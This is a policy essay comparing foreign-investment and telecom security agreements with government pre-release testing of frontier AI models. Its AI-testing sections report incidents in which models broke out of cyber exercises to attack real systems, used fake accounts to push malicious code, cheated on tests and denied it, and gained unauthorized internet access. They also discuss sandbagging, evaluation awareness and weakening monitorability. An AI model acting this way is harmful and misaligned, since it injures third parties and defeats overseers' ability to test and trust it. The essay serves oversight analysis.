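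The other arrangements add little public information. The White House announced no penalty for breaking the Joint Commitment. The August framework could contain one, but officials have consistently described the framework as voluntary. The government can still use other laws. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic, although it did not present that order as a punishment for breaking the company's testing agreement.

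If Congress let CAISI or another agency fine developers, it could not copy the CFIUS limits, because they depend mostly on the value of a deal and there is no deal when an American company releases its own model. A flat maximum of $5 million would barely deter a company that earns billions a year, so the limit would have to rise with the developer's revenue.

The speed of a penalty would matter even more than its size. T-Mobile still runs the network it ran in 2020, so a fine in 2024 could change how it handles data. An AI developer fined three years after skipping a test would have replaced the model several times by then. Requiring the developer to hand over the model within a few days, and to add no new customers until testers had finished, would protect the public sooner. A written finding and a late test might be enough for an honest mistake, such as treating a major upgrade as a minor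 one. A fine would make more sense for a developer that hid the upgrade or repeated the mistake.

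## What inspection and testing can establish: TikTok and AI evaluation

Officials can penalize only the breaches they learn about, and they often depend on the company to disclose them. In the Senate subcommittee's 2020 report on Chinese carriers, officials acknowledged that they cannot see everything a company does and rely on it to report its own failures. Inspectors can check a carrier's equipment and access logs during a one-day visit, but they can't monitor its engineers for the rest of the year.

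### Self-reporting and trust

Self-reporting works best with companies that would probably have behaved well anyway. Suppose two companies each have an engineer abroad who opens protected records. The honest company reports this to its monitoring agency the next morning. The other company is helping a foreign intelligence service and tells nobody, so officials in Washington think its agreement is working.

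Officials therefore want to trust a company before they sign an agreement with it. When they opposed China Mobile's license application, they said mitigation requires a "baseline level of trust" that the carrier will follow its agreement scrupulously and report its own violations, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Blocks China Mobile USA from Entering the US Telecom Market*.

The FCC relied on the same reasoning in *In the Matter of Digitalsystem Technology Inc* (2026), when it refused a license to a California company controlled by a Chinese citizen. Digitalsystem had offered many of the usual commitments. It would appoint an independent security officer, name an American contact for law enforcement, and tell Team Telecom within 15 days if a foreign government asked for customer data. Officials could easily have checked the first two, but they would probably never have heard of a secret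 request from Hong Kong unless Digitalsystem told them.

Digitalsystem had already given officials conflicting answers about whether it could carry out lawful wiretaps. It had also never fully listed the vendors and foreign staff who would have access to its systems. The company replied that it had corrected the inconsistencies, but the FCC concluded that it could not rely on Digitalsystem to keep its commitments or report violations.

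CFIUS seems to take a similar view. According to *After the mitigation boom* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, the Committee has generally assumed that it can't rely on Chinese parties to comply, so most of its active agreements are with investors from allied countries.

This is a sensible way to choose partners, but it limits what the results can show. If most companies with agreements have owners from friendly countries, a low number of serious breaches is weak evidence that an agreement could restrain a hostile owner. TikTok tried to write an agreement that could restrain such an owner.

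### The TikTok draft agreement

After buying the app Musical.ly, ByteDance, a company based in China, relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) describes what followed. CFIUS began asking about the purchase in 2019. In August 2020 it concluded that TikTok could not adequately reduce the risk, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets that supported TikTok's American operations. TikTok sued. In February 2021 the court put the case on hold so the company and the Biden administration could look for another solution.

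TikTok says the two sides held at least 14 meetings or calls and that it gave nine written presentations. It submitted its last proposal in August 2022. The redacted copy in the U.S. Supreme Court's case file is dated August 23.

The draft used familiar CFIUS terms on a much larger scale, since TikTok had about 170 million monthly U.S. users. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would operate independently of ByteDance, and the government could approve or reject its key managers. ByteDance could see users' personal information only under limited-access rules, but it could still receive data that users had made public or agreed to share, and some encrypted details, such as phone numbers, that the system needed for routing.

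Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the data in the United States and inspect TikTok's source code, including the recommendation engine, which chooses the videos each person sees. In certain circumstances, the government could order TikTok to shut down its American platform. TikTok called this a "kill switch" and said that no CFIUS agreement had ever contained such a powerful remedy.

### Why officials rejected the draft

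Some of the government's objections were to the terms themselves. Certain data would still flow to China, ByteDance executives could still direct the American business, and ByteDance employees, some of them in China, would keep writing the code. Tighter terms might have addressed some of these objections, although TikTok said its American and global apps were highly integrated, so separating them fully would have been difficult.

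Better wording could not solve the other problems. Officials did not trust ByteDance or the new subsidiary to comply in good faith, and said they lacked the visibility and resources to check. They predicted that the subsidiary's staff would give in to ByteDance's demands, even if the staff knew the Chinese government was behind those demands.

The two sides also disagreed about how much Oracle could find. TikTok argued that Oracle could use standard industry methods and finish its initial review in 180 days. After long technical discussions with Oracle, officials still doubted that the review would be good enough. They added that even if Oracle could check every line, China could use commercial features to influence the platform in ways that a code review would not reveal. For example, TikTok's staff could promote particular videos, and the code for this would look the same whether they were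 promoting a singer or helping a foreign government.

The shutdown right had a similar weakness. TikTok pointed out that officials could use it if the company ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data. But officials would have to discover the violation first, and they wanted to be able to act on their own intelligence about a threat.

Officials had no proof that China had manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok. The D.C. Circuit observed that the manipulation might not have happened, or that the government might have been unable to detect it. No company could disprove the second possibility. The judges could also consider the government's claim that ByteDance had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands, and the fact that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction.

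### The rulings and the sale

In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok's distribution from January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on December 6, 2024. The judges treated the disputes over Oracle, the subsidiary and the shutdown right as questions of judgment for the President's officials and Congress, and did not find that the draft agreement would have failed. They also warned that involving the government in the daily operations of a major communications platform would raise its own free speech problems.

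The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, relying on the risk to Americans' data rather than the fear of manipulation. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times while his administration arranged a new ownership structure. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American business's data security and recommendation algorithm. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent.

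The settlement reused parts of the 2022 draft. Oracle still guards the data and reviews the code, but it is now also an investor, so it has a stake in the business it checks. The main difference is that ByteDance no longer has majority control, so officials don't have to rely as much on its good faith. They still need someone to check the algorithm, which ByteDance originally developed.

### A government test of Claude Mythos 5

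AI testers can learn some things without trusting the developer, because they can run the product themselves. The American and British institutes published their first joint pre-release tests in late 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Newer models have since overtaken both. Days after the June 2026 executive order, the administration told the American institute, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Tech Policy Press. Much of the recent public evidence therefore comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

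One of AISI's tests attracted attention because it went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, because a real attacker would have it.

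AISI ran the exercise 43 times. In nine runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it tried to slip malicious code into software that other people use (a supply-chain attack). It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

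AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were more prominent in Mythos 5.

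The incident happened in July, about a month after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, but testers can use the same kind of exercise before a launch. The incident also gives some idea of how long testing takes. AISI reported it on August 4 and published its investigation 80 days later, on October 23. The 30-day review in the June executive order would have ended long before anyone could explain the results. Officials might not need an explanation to see that the behavior was dangerous, but they would need one to judge whether a repair had worked.

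The incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. These changes make sense, but a model without internet access can't use some of the tools that a real attacker would have, so testers may have to choose between running a test safely and measuring the danger accurately.

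### What a short test can miss

A model can behave differently each time it gets the same task. Mythos 5 stayed within the exercise in 34 of its 43 runs, so a tester who tried it only once or twice could easily have missed the problem. If a model does something dangerous in only one run out of 100, and the runs are independent, testers who make 43 runs have about a 65 percent chance of never seeing it. They would need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. That may be practical for a short exercise, but not for a task that takes a model several days.

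A model may also fail an early test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. A criminal with the finished product can keep trying for months, and thousands of other users can try at the same time.

Better safeguards make it harder for a short test to find the weaknesses that remain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on about two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI got around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time it needed to find a general, or "universal," jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. If that continues, short tests will more often end before the testers find a weakness that a patient attacker would find later. Amazon's researchers found a way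 around Fable 5's safeguards despite thousands of hours of testing before the model's release.

Test scores can also mislead because models cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models AISI examined cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. For example, a model might find the answer stored on the test system instead of breaking into the target, and its score would then exaggerate its skill at the intended task. In another AISI exercise, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. AISI warned that its counts of cheating were minimums because its automated monitoring could miss some attempts.

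A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. That finding predates the strongest current models. A dishonest developer is a more immediate risk, because it could train or instruct a model to do badly on a government test. Testers with only an ordinary connection to the model would find this hard to detect.

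### When a model recognizes a test

An AI model may work out from the task that it is being tested, even without the advance notice that a company gets of a site visit. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the results will poorly predict how it behaves with customers.

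The 96 percent figure doesn't show that this happened. A model can mention the possibility of a test and then act exactly as it would have otherwise. If it also suspects a test nearly all the time during ordinary work, it can't use that suspicion to tell the two situations apart.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether suspicion of being tested affects what its models do, by examining signals inside the models as well as their written answers. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that these signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior. The objection is fair, because officials deciding whether to worry about a model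 need to know whether it would have behaved worse without that awareness.

A model's belief that it is being tested could make its behavior better or worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were part of a simulation, so the belief may have made its behavior worse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, though a developer could be tempted to dismiss it on the grounds that the model thought nobody would get hurt. The advice is sound because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated could make the same mistake in real use.

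Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reported that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test. If two organizations with such close access can't agree on the cause, a government office with a few weeks of access probably can't determine it either.

Testers can learn something from a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

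A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when officials want to measure an ability. A model that breaks into a test network has that ability, whether or not it recognizes the test. Its awareness matters most when officials want to know how it will behave without supervision.

### After the test and before the release

Tech Policy Press notes that further training after a test can change a model's capabilities with very little computing power, so a rule based only on computing power could miss the change. It adds that several models working together can create risks that no test of a single model would show. For example, one model might find a flaw in a hospital's network and report it to another that has access to the tools to exploit it.

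Other dangers arise long before a model is released. From September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. A government test just before launch would have come too late, because the model was still in research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff.

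Anthropic had a similar problem with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as one of four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cyber tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error connected them to the real internet.

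Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the January incident and found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The company appears to have looked hard and reported what it found, but it still took seven months to notice the January incident. Self-reporting can therefore fail even when a company is honest, because the company may not know about every incident.

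A model may also pose more risk inside the company than through its customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates a catastrophe caused by a model behaving in unintended ways as less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. Employees may give a model access to valuable code and computers that no customer could reach.

Pre-release testing covers only part of what developers do to look for such problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behavior. Government testers can run fixed tests and some audits in a few weeks, but they can't monitor months of training unless the developer shares its records or lets them work inside the company. Officials would then again depend on the developer's honesty, much as Team Telecom depends on a carrier's.

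### Direct evidence about the product

Even with these limits, testing lets officials observe how a model behaves, whereas CFIUS usually has to judge what a foreign owner might do. CFIUS can check who has a password, but it can't test how the owner would respond if a foreign government demanded the records. AISI could give Mythos 5 the same exercise 43 times, rebuild the exercise as a simulation, and test other companies' models for comparison.

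Few proposed CFIUS safeguards examined a product as closely as Oracle's review of TikTok's code. Officials thought the review inadequate, partly because people at ByteDance could still influence the platform in ways the code would not show. An AI model's behavior also depends on its instructions and tools, but testers can at least vary these and see what changes. Tests can show that a model is able to break into a hospital's network even if officials don't know the developer's intentions.

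Officials can draw much firmer conclusions from a dangerous test result than from a reassuring one. If a model completes an attack without cheating, they know it has the ability, and the developer can't easily argue otherwise. If it fails, they know only that these testers did not succeed with this version in the time they had. Tests therefore give a government a stronger basis for deciding when to require more safeguards than for certifying a model as safe.

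Repeating some of the tests after launch would also show whether the developer had supplied the right model. Testers could run a secret set of tasks before release and again on the public version, with the same safeguards and tools. A large difference wouldn't prove deception, since developers often make late changes, but officials would know what to ask about.

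## Confidentiality, political discretion and how long agreements last

Testers who find a way around a model's safeguards have good reason to keep the details private until the developer fixes the problem. CFIUS also works mostly in private, but Congress has specified what it must disclose, while no statute does so for the testing of AI models.

### What CFIUS keeps secret and what it reports

With limited exceptions, CFIUS can't reveal what companies tell it or even confirm that they filed. Companies would be less willing to hand over source code or customer lists if their rivals could ask to see them.

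Congress learns more than the public does. CFIUS must give it a list of every notice, with the outcome, basic information about the parties and the nature of the American business. CFIUS must also brief members who ask, and must tell Congress in the classified version of its annual report when it has recommended that the President stop a deal. Lawmakers added to these duties as they gave CFIUS more power. Takiguchi, in *Economic Security as National Security*, notes that a 1992 amendment extended reporting to cases in which the President decided not to block a deal, and that the 2018 law required more detailed annual reports.

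The public version is mostly statistics and general descriptions. If officials take more than ten business days on average to respond to notices, they have to explain why. A foreign investor can learn that CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations filed in 2025 without asking for anything more, and took 30 days on average. But the investor can't find out whether CFIUS gave a competitor easier terms, because the report doesn't name the companies or match conditions to deals.

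Outsiders can therefore judge how fast CFIUS works and how often it imposes conditions, but not whether it treats similar buyers alike. They can at least read the rules, because the statute, regulations, penalty guidelines and 2026 risk matrix are public.

### The unpublished AI framework

The rules in the August 2026 framework for AI models are themselves secret. Axios noted that the June executive order doesn't require officials to publish the framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the administration feedback on a draft, so the companies with the most at stake had a say in rules that their customers and smaller competitors haven't seen.

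Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued them on September 1. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a White House official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean officials would "broadcast" it. The government produced 132 pages in mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed.

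On October 30 the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list of what it withheld:

| Record | Pages | Stated reasons for withholding |
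|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

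Even without the documents, the descriptions show that the 28 messages identify partners "cleared" for early access to a model, and that the earliest dates from five weeks before officials finished the framework. This supports the reports that the government was approving OpenAI's customers in June, although a White House official said at the time that companies needed no permission to release their models.

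The list is less helpful on the government's legal authority. Protect Democracy had asked which law the framework rests on, and officials identified only one record in response, the draft order from May. Outsiders still don't know whether government lawyers cited a particular statute or thought a voluntary program didn't need one.

The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified, so it also fits poorly with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of early November.

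### Demands from Congress

Six days after the order against Anthropic, a bipartisan group of House members also asked why the administration had issued it and whether other developers should expect the same, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

Five Democratic senators sent a longer list of questions on August 3, in a letter posted by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk. They also asked what legal authority officials have when they informally tell a developer to change a model, especially if they mention export controls in the same conversation. The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

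*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wrote in October to ask how much influence the industry had over the framework. Members of Congress have a legal right to a briefing when CFIUS recommends a prohibition, but officials don't have to answer a senator's letter about a restricted AI model.

### How much secrecy the tests need

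The government has sound reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to fail them on purpose. A foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack American testers can't detect. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find out which companies hold a powerful model that nobody else can get. Officials compiled that list from developers' confidential customer lists, which competitors would like to read.

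These reasons apply much less to the procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a letter to President Trump from 28 groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen. The groups accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements and structure (ARI, 2026). Protect Democracy likewise says it isn't seeking the classified tests or thresholds. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for the group that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing, so it objects to how officials make the rules, not to testing itself.

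Export controls are a precedent for publishing a threshold while keeping the tests secret. As Tech Policy Press explains, the government has long published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels that bring a product under the rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company can check a product against the published thresholds before it spends money on a license application.

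An AI threshold would be harder to write, because hacking ability has no unit comparable to the length of an encryption key. A published threshold would have to be a rough description, such as "can break into a defended corporate network without human help," and developers would argue about borderline cases. But a small developer could still use a rough description to decide whether to contact the government.

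Tech Policy Press also proposes that officials choose from a fixed set of outcomes, give written reasons and publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed and for how long. If officials did not decide before the review period ended, the developer could release the model. These measures would not help anyone attack a computer, and they would let outsiders judge the reviews about as well as they can judge CFIUS.

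Developers have shown that detailed disclosure is possible even after a serious incident. On August 26, about six weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. Protect Democracy argues that safety researchers now working on this kind of failure can't tell whether the government's review tests for it.

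### U.S. Steel and the golden share

Secrecy matters more when officials have a lot of discretion, and the sale of U.S. Steel shows how much Section 721 allows. In December 2023, Nippon Steel agreed to buy the company for $14.9 billion. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale, and U.S. Steel is based in Pennsylvania, which both parties badly wanted to win in the 2024 election. President Biden said in March 2024 that the company should stay in American hands, months before CFIUS finished its review.

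CFIUS members couldn't agree on whether conditions would deal with the risk, so they left the decision to Biden, who prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025. Donald Trump had also opposed the sale during the campaign. In April 2025, as president, he ordered a new review, and in June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a security agreement.

Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028. U.S. Steel's chief executive and a majority of its directors must be American citizens. The government also received a "golden share," a single share with special powers instead of a normal financial stake. It lets the President choose one director and gives the government a veto over certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, sending jobs or production abroad, and closing some plants.

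CFIUS reported this in one sentence of its annual report for 2025. It said that it had adopted an agreement after a new review of a deal that a presidential order had prohibited. It named neither company, so a reader who hadn't followed the news would not know that the deal involved one of the world's best-known steelmakers.

Some of the terms have a real security justification. Under Section 721, CFIUS is to consider the domestic production that national defense needs and how foreign control of an industry affects the country's capacity to supply it. The military needs steel for ships and vehicles. Nippon Steel also has mills in Japan, so in a slump it might close an American mill to keep a Japanese one open. A veto over moving production abroad guards against that.

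Other terms look more like economic policy. The company's name has no obvious effect on whether the Navy can buy steel plate, and Japan is a close ally. Section 721 allows conditions only for a risk that arises from the transaction, but an American owner might also close an old mill or leave Pittsburgh. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration reportedly objected on the basis of the golden share. The reversal protected jobs in Illinois but did not clearly prevent a foreign threat.

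The agreement probably serves both purposes. Takiguchi counts the U.S. Steel decision among several questionable uses of the President's power and argues that Washington has increasingly treated economic interests as security interests. Dechert expects CFIUS to treat the agreement as a precedent and ask for new kinds of conditions in other prominent deals.

Officials who negotiate with AI developers have even more freedom, because no statute ties their requests to a particular risk. They could offer a quick review to a developer that agreed to build its next data center in a politically important state. There is no evidence that anyone has done so. A law that limited conditions to listed risks would give a developer grounds to refuse, although a similar limit in Section 721 did little for Nippon Steel, which wanted the deal badly enough to accept the terms.

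### What a company can challenge in court

A company that thinks its treatment was political is unlikely to get a court to agree. The leading case is *Ralls v. CFIUS*. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used for training, without telling CFIUS beforehand. President Obama ordered it to sell them, and Ralls sued, partly because the government had never shown it the evidence.

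In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. Officials should have told the company about the action they planned, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond, but they did not have to show it anything classified. The judges did not consider whether the wind farms endangered the Navy, because Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the President's findings. Ralls and the government settled the following year.

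Takiguchi concludes that a foreign investor can contest the process behind a presidential decision but has virtually no way to contest its substance. Deleting Section 721's bar on judicial review wouldn't be enough, because Supreme Court precedents separately protect many presidential decisions from review. Takiguchi therefore wants Congress to let courts set aside a decision when the President exceeds or abuses the power under Section 721. The standard would be based on how judges handle economic sanctions. Judges would still defer heavily on intelligence matters, so most prohibitions would probably survive. The change would matter most in a case like U.S. Steel, where a court could ask what the threat was.

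An AI developer's rights depend on which power officials use against it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California examined the Pentagon's reasons for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless," according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported that the judge saw no credible threat behind the designation and viewed it as retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration.

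A developer might find it harder to challenge an order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. The 2018 export control law exempts most Commerce Department decisions under it from the usual court review of agency actions. A developer could still argue that officials violated the Constitution, as Ralls did. According to Protect Democracy, the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, and Anthropic says it received no written account of the evidence.

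Even a ruling in the developer's favor can come too late. Anthropic waited about six months for one, and Ralls almost two years. The right to see the unclassified evidence within a day or two and answer it within a week would help a developer more than a full trial the following year. In a real emergency, officials could restrict the model first and hold the hearing immediately afterward.

### Free speech and licensing

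A law that required government approval for AI models would also raise a First Amendment question, because courts are suspicious of any rule that requires permission before someone can speak or publish. Lawyers call such a rule a prior restraint.

Whether a model counts as speech is unsettled. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They think it probably also protects text that people write with a model, much as it protects their other writing. The model itself would have no speech rights.

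The closest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it, but federal rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. He argued that the code was a way of communicating ideas to other researchers, and a district judge agreed. The appeals court also sided with him, objecting that the licensing system had no firm deadline and no review by a court. It did not extend its reasoning to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people rarely read. The case ended without a binding ruling.

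Model weights are closer to object code than to a published article, because people can learn little from reading them. A government would therefore have a stronger legal case for restricting the release of weights than for stopping researchers from publishing a training method. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing research much more strictly, allowing it only when the threat is direct, immediate and irreparable.

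Even if models count as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a properly designed licensing system. The Supreme Court described the necessary safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The censor has to decide within a short, fixed time. To forbid a film, it has to go to court and prove its case, and the court has to rule promptly.

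A licensing law for AI could meet these conditions by giving officials 30 days to test a model and then requiring them to allow its release or go before a judge. The law would also be easier to defend if it covered hacking or biological weapons but not a model's political answers. Mark and Scher, who work for groups concerned with the dangers of AI, add that agencies would need a new law from Congress, because courts expect clear authorization for such important decisions. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI.

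Most of these safeguards do not apply under the voluntary framework. When a developer delays a launch because an official asked, there may be no order for a judge to review. The developer would first have to show that the request was really a threat, and a company that hopes for the government's goodwill is unlikely to try.

### Agreements that outlast the risk

Most CFIUS agreements have had no end date. Freshfields, a law firm that helps companies get out of them, calls the outdated ones "zombie" agreements. They cost companies money for audits and reports, and they take up the time of officials who could be monitoring more dangerous cases.

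In February 2025, President Trump's America First Investment Policy told agencies to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex and open-ended" agreements. It favors concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date. The buyer of the Ohio medical records company, for instance, might have to move the records to separate servers within six months, after which its obligations would end.

Under this approach, though, the buyer would still own the company and could move the records back a year later, because no agreement would forbid it. One-time steps work best when they are hard to reverse, as when the company sells the division that holds the records. For other risks, officials may need a promise that lasts as long as the foreign ownership does.

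New laws can also make old obligations unnecessary. Many CFIUS agreements were written to prevent transfers of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries, which a Justice Department program has restricted since April 2025. CFIUS can impose conditions only when other laws don't deal adequately with a risk, so the reason for some older agreements may no longer exist. Freshfields says that most agreements let the parties change or end terms that are no longer necessary. It advises companies to match each obligation to the original risk and show what has changed, since officials may know about threats that the company doesn't.

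CFIUS ended 23 agreements and sets of conditions in 2025 and substantially changed four others. At that rate it would need about ten years to end the 234 that remained. CFIUS doesn't publish its reasons, and some of the 23 may have ended because the foreign owner sold the business rather than because officials reconsidered the risk.

### Permissions that nobody revisits

Telecom licensing has had the opposite problem, because an international Section 214 authorization has traditionally had no expiration date. A carrier could keep one for decades unless officials decided to reopen the case. During the 20 years that China Unicom's American subsidiary held one, China became a much more serious intelligence rival, but nothing in the license required anyone to reconsider it.

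Team Telecom can review old licenses, but it has no schedule for doing so. In 2023 the FCC proposed making carriers renew their authorizations, possibly every ten years. Undersea cable licenses already expire after 25 years. Renewal makes the carrier, rather than officials, start the case by submitting current information about its owners and equipment. It would also give a small staff many more cases, most of them harmless.

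The CFIUS and telecom problems both arose because nobody had to review the arrangement by a certain date. A review every few years would have caught both the company whose audits no longer served a purpose and the carrier whose owner had become a greater risk.

### End dates for AI models

A review every few years would be useless for a frontier model, because its developer may replace it within months. Protect Democracy argues that information about the government's framework can become outdated within weeks, because each new model brings another round of reviews and decisions about access. Terms written for a single model can expire with it, while the agreement with the developer continues.

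Some promises should therefore end when a specified event occurs instead of on a set date. If officials ask a developer to repair a safeguard and limit the model to 20 customers in the meantime, the limit should end when testers confirm the repair. If the limit has no stated end, the developer has to keep asking for permission to add customers, and officials can use the delay to ask for other concessions.

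Favorable test results should expire too, because developers change their models and users find new jailbreaks. The government could require a new test whenever the developer gives the model an important new ability, and at least every six months while customers still use it. This would prevent an AI version of the China Unicom problem, in which officials rely for years on a decision about a very different product.

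A developer's promise to protect a model's weights has to last longer, because a thief could still use a stolen copy after the model is retired. The promise should continue until the developer deletes the weights or the model is no more dangerous than models anyone can download. It makes no sense for an open model after release.

The agreement with the developer also needs an end date, perhaps after two years, so that both sides have to reconsider terms written for older technology. Tech Policy Press suggests that the whole framework should also lapse if officials repeatedly fail to report on their reviews, unless Congress renews it.

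End dates also create a risk that an agreement will lapse before the two sides renew it. GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That law has an expiration date, and Congress let the protections lapse for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. If a testing agreement lapsed shortly before a major launch, officials could lose access to the model when they most needed it. A short automatic extension would preserve access while the two sides negotiated.

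Secrecy could have an end date as well. Officials have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while people can still use it. Once the developer has fixed the flaw and retired the model, and testers have checked that the jailbreak doesn't work on its successor, the testers could publish what they found and how the developer responded. Because models are replaced so quickly, the public might wait a year or two, much less than it usually waits for classified records.
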